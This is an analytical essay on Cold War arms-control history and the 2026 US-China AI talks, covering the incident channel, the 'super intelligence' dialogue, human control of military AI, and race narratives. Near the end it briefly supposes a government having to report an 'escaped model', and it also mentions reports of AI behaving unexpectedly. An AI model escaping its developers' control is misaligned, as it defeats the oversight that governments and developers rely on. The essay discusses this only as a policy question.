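Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that Gorbachev had little choice. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and by Western estimates, military spending was around 15 per cent of national output, against about 6 per cent in the United States. The country was also cut off from the international networks of companies developing new technology. Brooks and Wohlforth found that even conservative officials saw the need to cut back, so new thinking may have been a respectable way to describe a retreat.

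Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that many of these officials resisted the policies Gorbachev chose. The timing also gives some support to the view that ideas mattered. The Soviet economy was already in trouble under Gorbachev's predecessors, but they walked out of the missile talks in November 1983. A poor country can also respond to decline by relying more on nuclear weapons, which cost less than large armies, as North Korea later did.

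The treaty itself saved little money. It covered under 5 per cent of the two countries' nuclear warheads, and destroying missiles and hosting inspectors cost money. But Gorbachev may have accepted it to make larger cuts in conventional forces possible later.

Soviet decline explains why Moscow needed a change better than why it chose this one. Decline also helped people with new ideas win promotion, so it is hard to separate its effects from those of the ideas. The United States had no comparable decline, but Reagan did not have to give up much, because he had proposed eliminating these missiles himself in 1981. Supporters of his military build-up can add that Moscow agreed only after NATO had deployed missiles worth trading for.

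Few people in Washington were persuaded by Gorbachev's words until he acted on them. He stopped nuclear tests for eighteen months, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that any treaty also limit American missile defences. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty broke down when rivalry returned. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned, and Trump also complained that the treaty left China free to build such weapons.

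### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit.

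According to the official Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House published almost the same wording, which appears alongside the Chinese version in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue covers AI in general, not just superintelligence.

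The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, but Chinese officials do not seem to have adopted it. The Chinese account of the next meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), uses "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His description, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), could fit very different rules. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that it should not act alone in "major military actions". A system that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval would break the broader rule but might comply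 with the narrower one.

According to the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account does not mention military AI. It is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it.

| Subject | What officials announced | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Talks about AI | Both governments announced a dialogue, with the next round due in November | Officials held one round in September |
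| AI incidents | Both governments announced a channel | The September texts did not define an incident |
| Military crises | The two armed forces promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" | They had not concluded it when they announced it |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent described an agreement between the presidents | Neither side had explained how it would work by late November |

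Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what the warnings would contain. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, that the two sides had run short of time in September and would discuss specifics in November. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, republished by 华尔街见闻, lists what they still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, how quickly to report an incident, which information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.

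It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. In that article, Gilad Abiri, the critic of the "Regulation Sacrifice", suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Earlier that month, Bessent had said in a speech that the dialogue would let the two sides compare how they test advanced models. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

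The military part of Bessent's account also had a precedent. In November 2024, Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covered fewer decisions than Bessent's account did, but both governments published it.

### Racing and talking in the same week

Officials kept describing AI as a race while they negotiated. In early October, days after the dialogue was announced, Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bloomberg reported that on the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that his government opposed any robust regulation of AI.

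Bessent dealt with the tension by treating competition and safety as separate issues. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but that requiring a human decision before a major military operation had "nothing to do with competition".

Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). These statements gave officials a way to defend the talks to Americans who distrusted both China and international regulation.

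### Why the two governments agreed

A new story of shared danger can explain only part of why the talks happened. Xi spoke of safety risks, and Bessent of risks that both countries face. But ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. He could have approved the talks without believing the story, and it is hard to argue that he did so because he had changed his mind about AI.

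AI capabilities had changed more than Trump's statements about AI. In May 2026 Bessent was already describing talks with China about guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he expected other companies' models to make the same kind of leap as Anthropic's Mythos, and that the Treasury was helping banks fix weaknesses in their software. If the talks were under way before most reports of AI behaving in unexpected ways appeared, those reports cannot explain why the talks began, though they may explain why the September agreement took the form of an incident channel.

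Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. The Treasury secretary led the American side, and the AI agreement appeared in the same list as lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side and two giant pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. In that respect, the two governments had made AI part of ordinary politics. Trade explains why the dialogue took place in this setting, but better trade relations do not by themselves give anyone a reason to set up a warning system for AI.

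Trump and Xi's personal diplomacy probably helped too. They planned to meet four times in 2026, and leaders need agreements to announce when they meet that often. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that their summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

The Biden years offer a rough comparison. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when relations were cooler and the two presidents met much less often, which suggests that both governments had a lasting interest in the subject. But they held no second round before Biden left office. The danger of AI may have been enough to start the talks, with later trade negotiations and frequent summits giving officials a reason to continue them.

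These explanations lead to different predictions about the dialogue. If it depends on trade, it should stop when the next tariff dispute begins. If it depends on Trump and Xi, it should fade when either leaves office. If fear of AI is the main cause, the dialogue should continue through a tariff dispute or a change of leader, and become more detailed after the next serious incident.

### China's story of cooperation

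Chinese officials have criticised the idea of an AI race for years. In October 2023 China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. At Davos in January 2025 the vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. That July the premier, Li Qiang, said AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

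Chinese officials repeated the message around the 2026 summits. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI and presented the dialogue with Washington as part of "strategic stability" between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the ministry again rejected political divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

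China would benefit if others accepted the story that AI is a shared project, because American chip controls would then look like an attack on everyone's progress. A system centred on the United Nations would also give more influence to developing countries, many of which have close ties with Beijing. Meanwhile, China subsidises its own chip industry and still officially aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

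Someone who benefits from a claim can still be right, as with the American companies that warn about dangerous AI. China's behaviour in the dialogue is better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. Its story would be more believable if it accepted duties that put it at some disadvantage, such as quickly reporting failures of its most advanced models.

A story can also be harder for others to use because of who else tells it. When Bernie Sanders held a panel with Chinese scientists, critics accused him of helping Chinese propaganda. Western opponents of nuclear weapons faced the same kind of accusation after 1950, when a Soviet-backed organisation collected millions of signatures for a ban on the bomb. An American politician who wants restraint may therefore do better to use Bessent's argument than the Chinese government's.

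### What race talk prevents

Rivals who talk of a race can still reach some agreements. Kennedy agreed to a hotline with the Soviet Union while racing it to the Moon, and the United States and China reached agreements on AI in 2024 and 2026 while each was trying to lead.

An American official used the race to justify the talks. In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China if China were ahead, and that the United States would use the discussions to spread its own practices and values. This makes cooperation acceptable to people who want to win. But the justification no longer holds if China catches up. If Chinese leaders reasoned the same way, the two countries would never talk, since they cannot both be ahead.

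The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that race narratives may limit cooperation to agreements that require little sacrifice. The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy weapons they had paid for, whereas the 2026 agreements between the United States and China did not require either country to give up chips or models, or to delay development. But the agreements may have been modest for other reasons. Both governments had commercial and military reasons to avoid greater sacrifices, and neither could yet check whether the other was keeping a promise about software.

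The incident channel could be a better test, because using it may put a government at a disadvantage. A government that reports an escaped model also shows its rival what its best systems can do and where its security is weak. Officials who think they are in a race will be tempted to stay silent, or to suspect that a warning from the other side is a trick. A line of communication does not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
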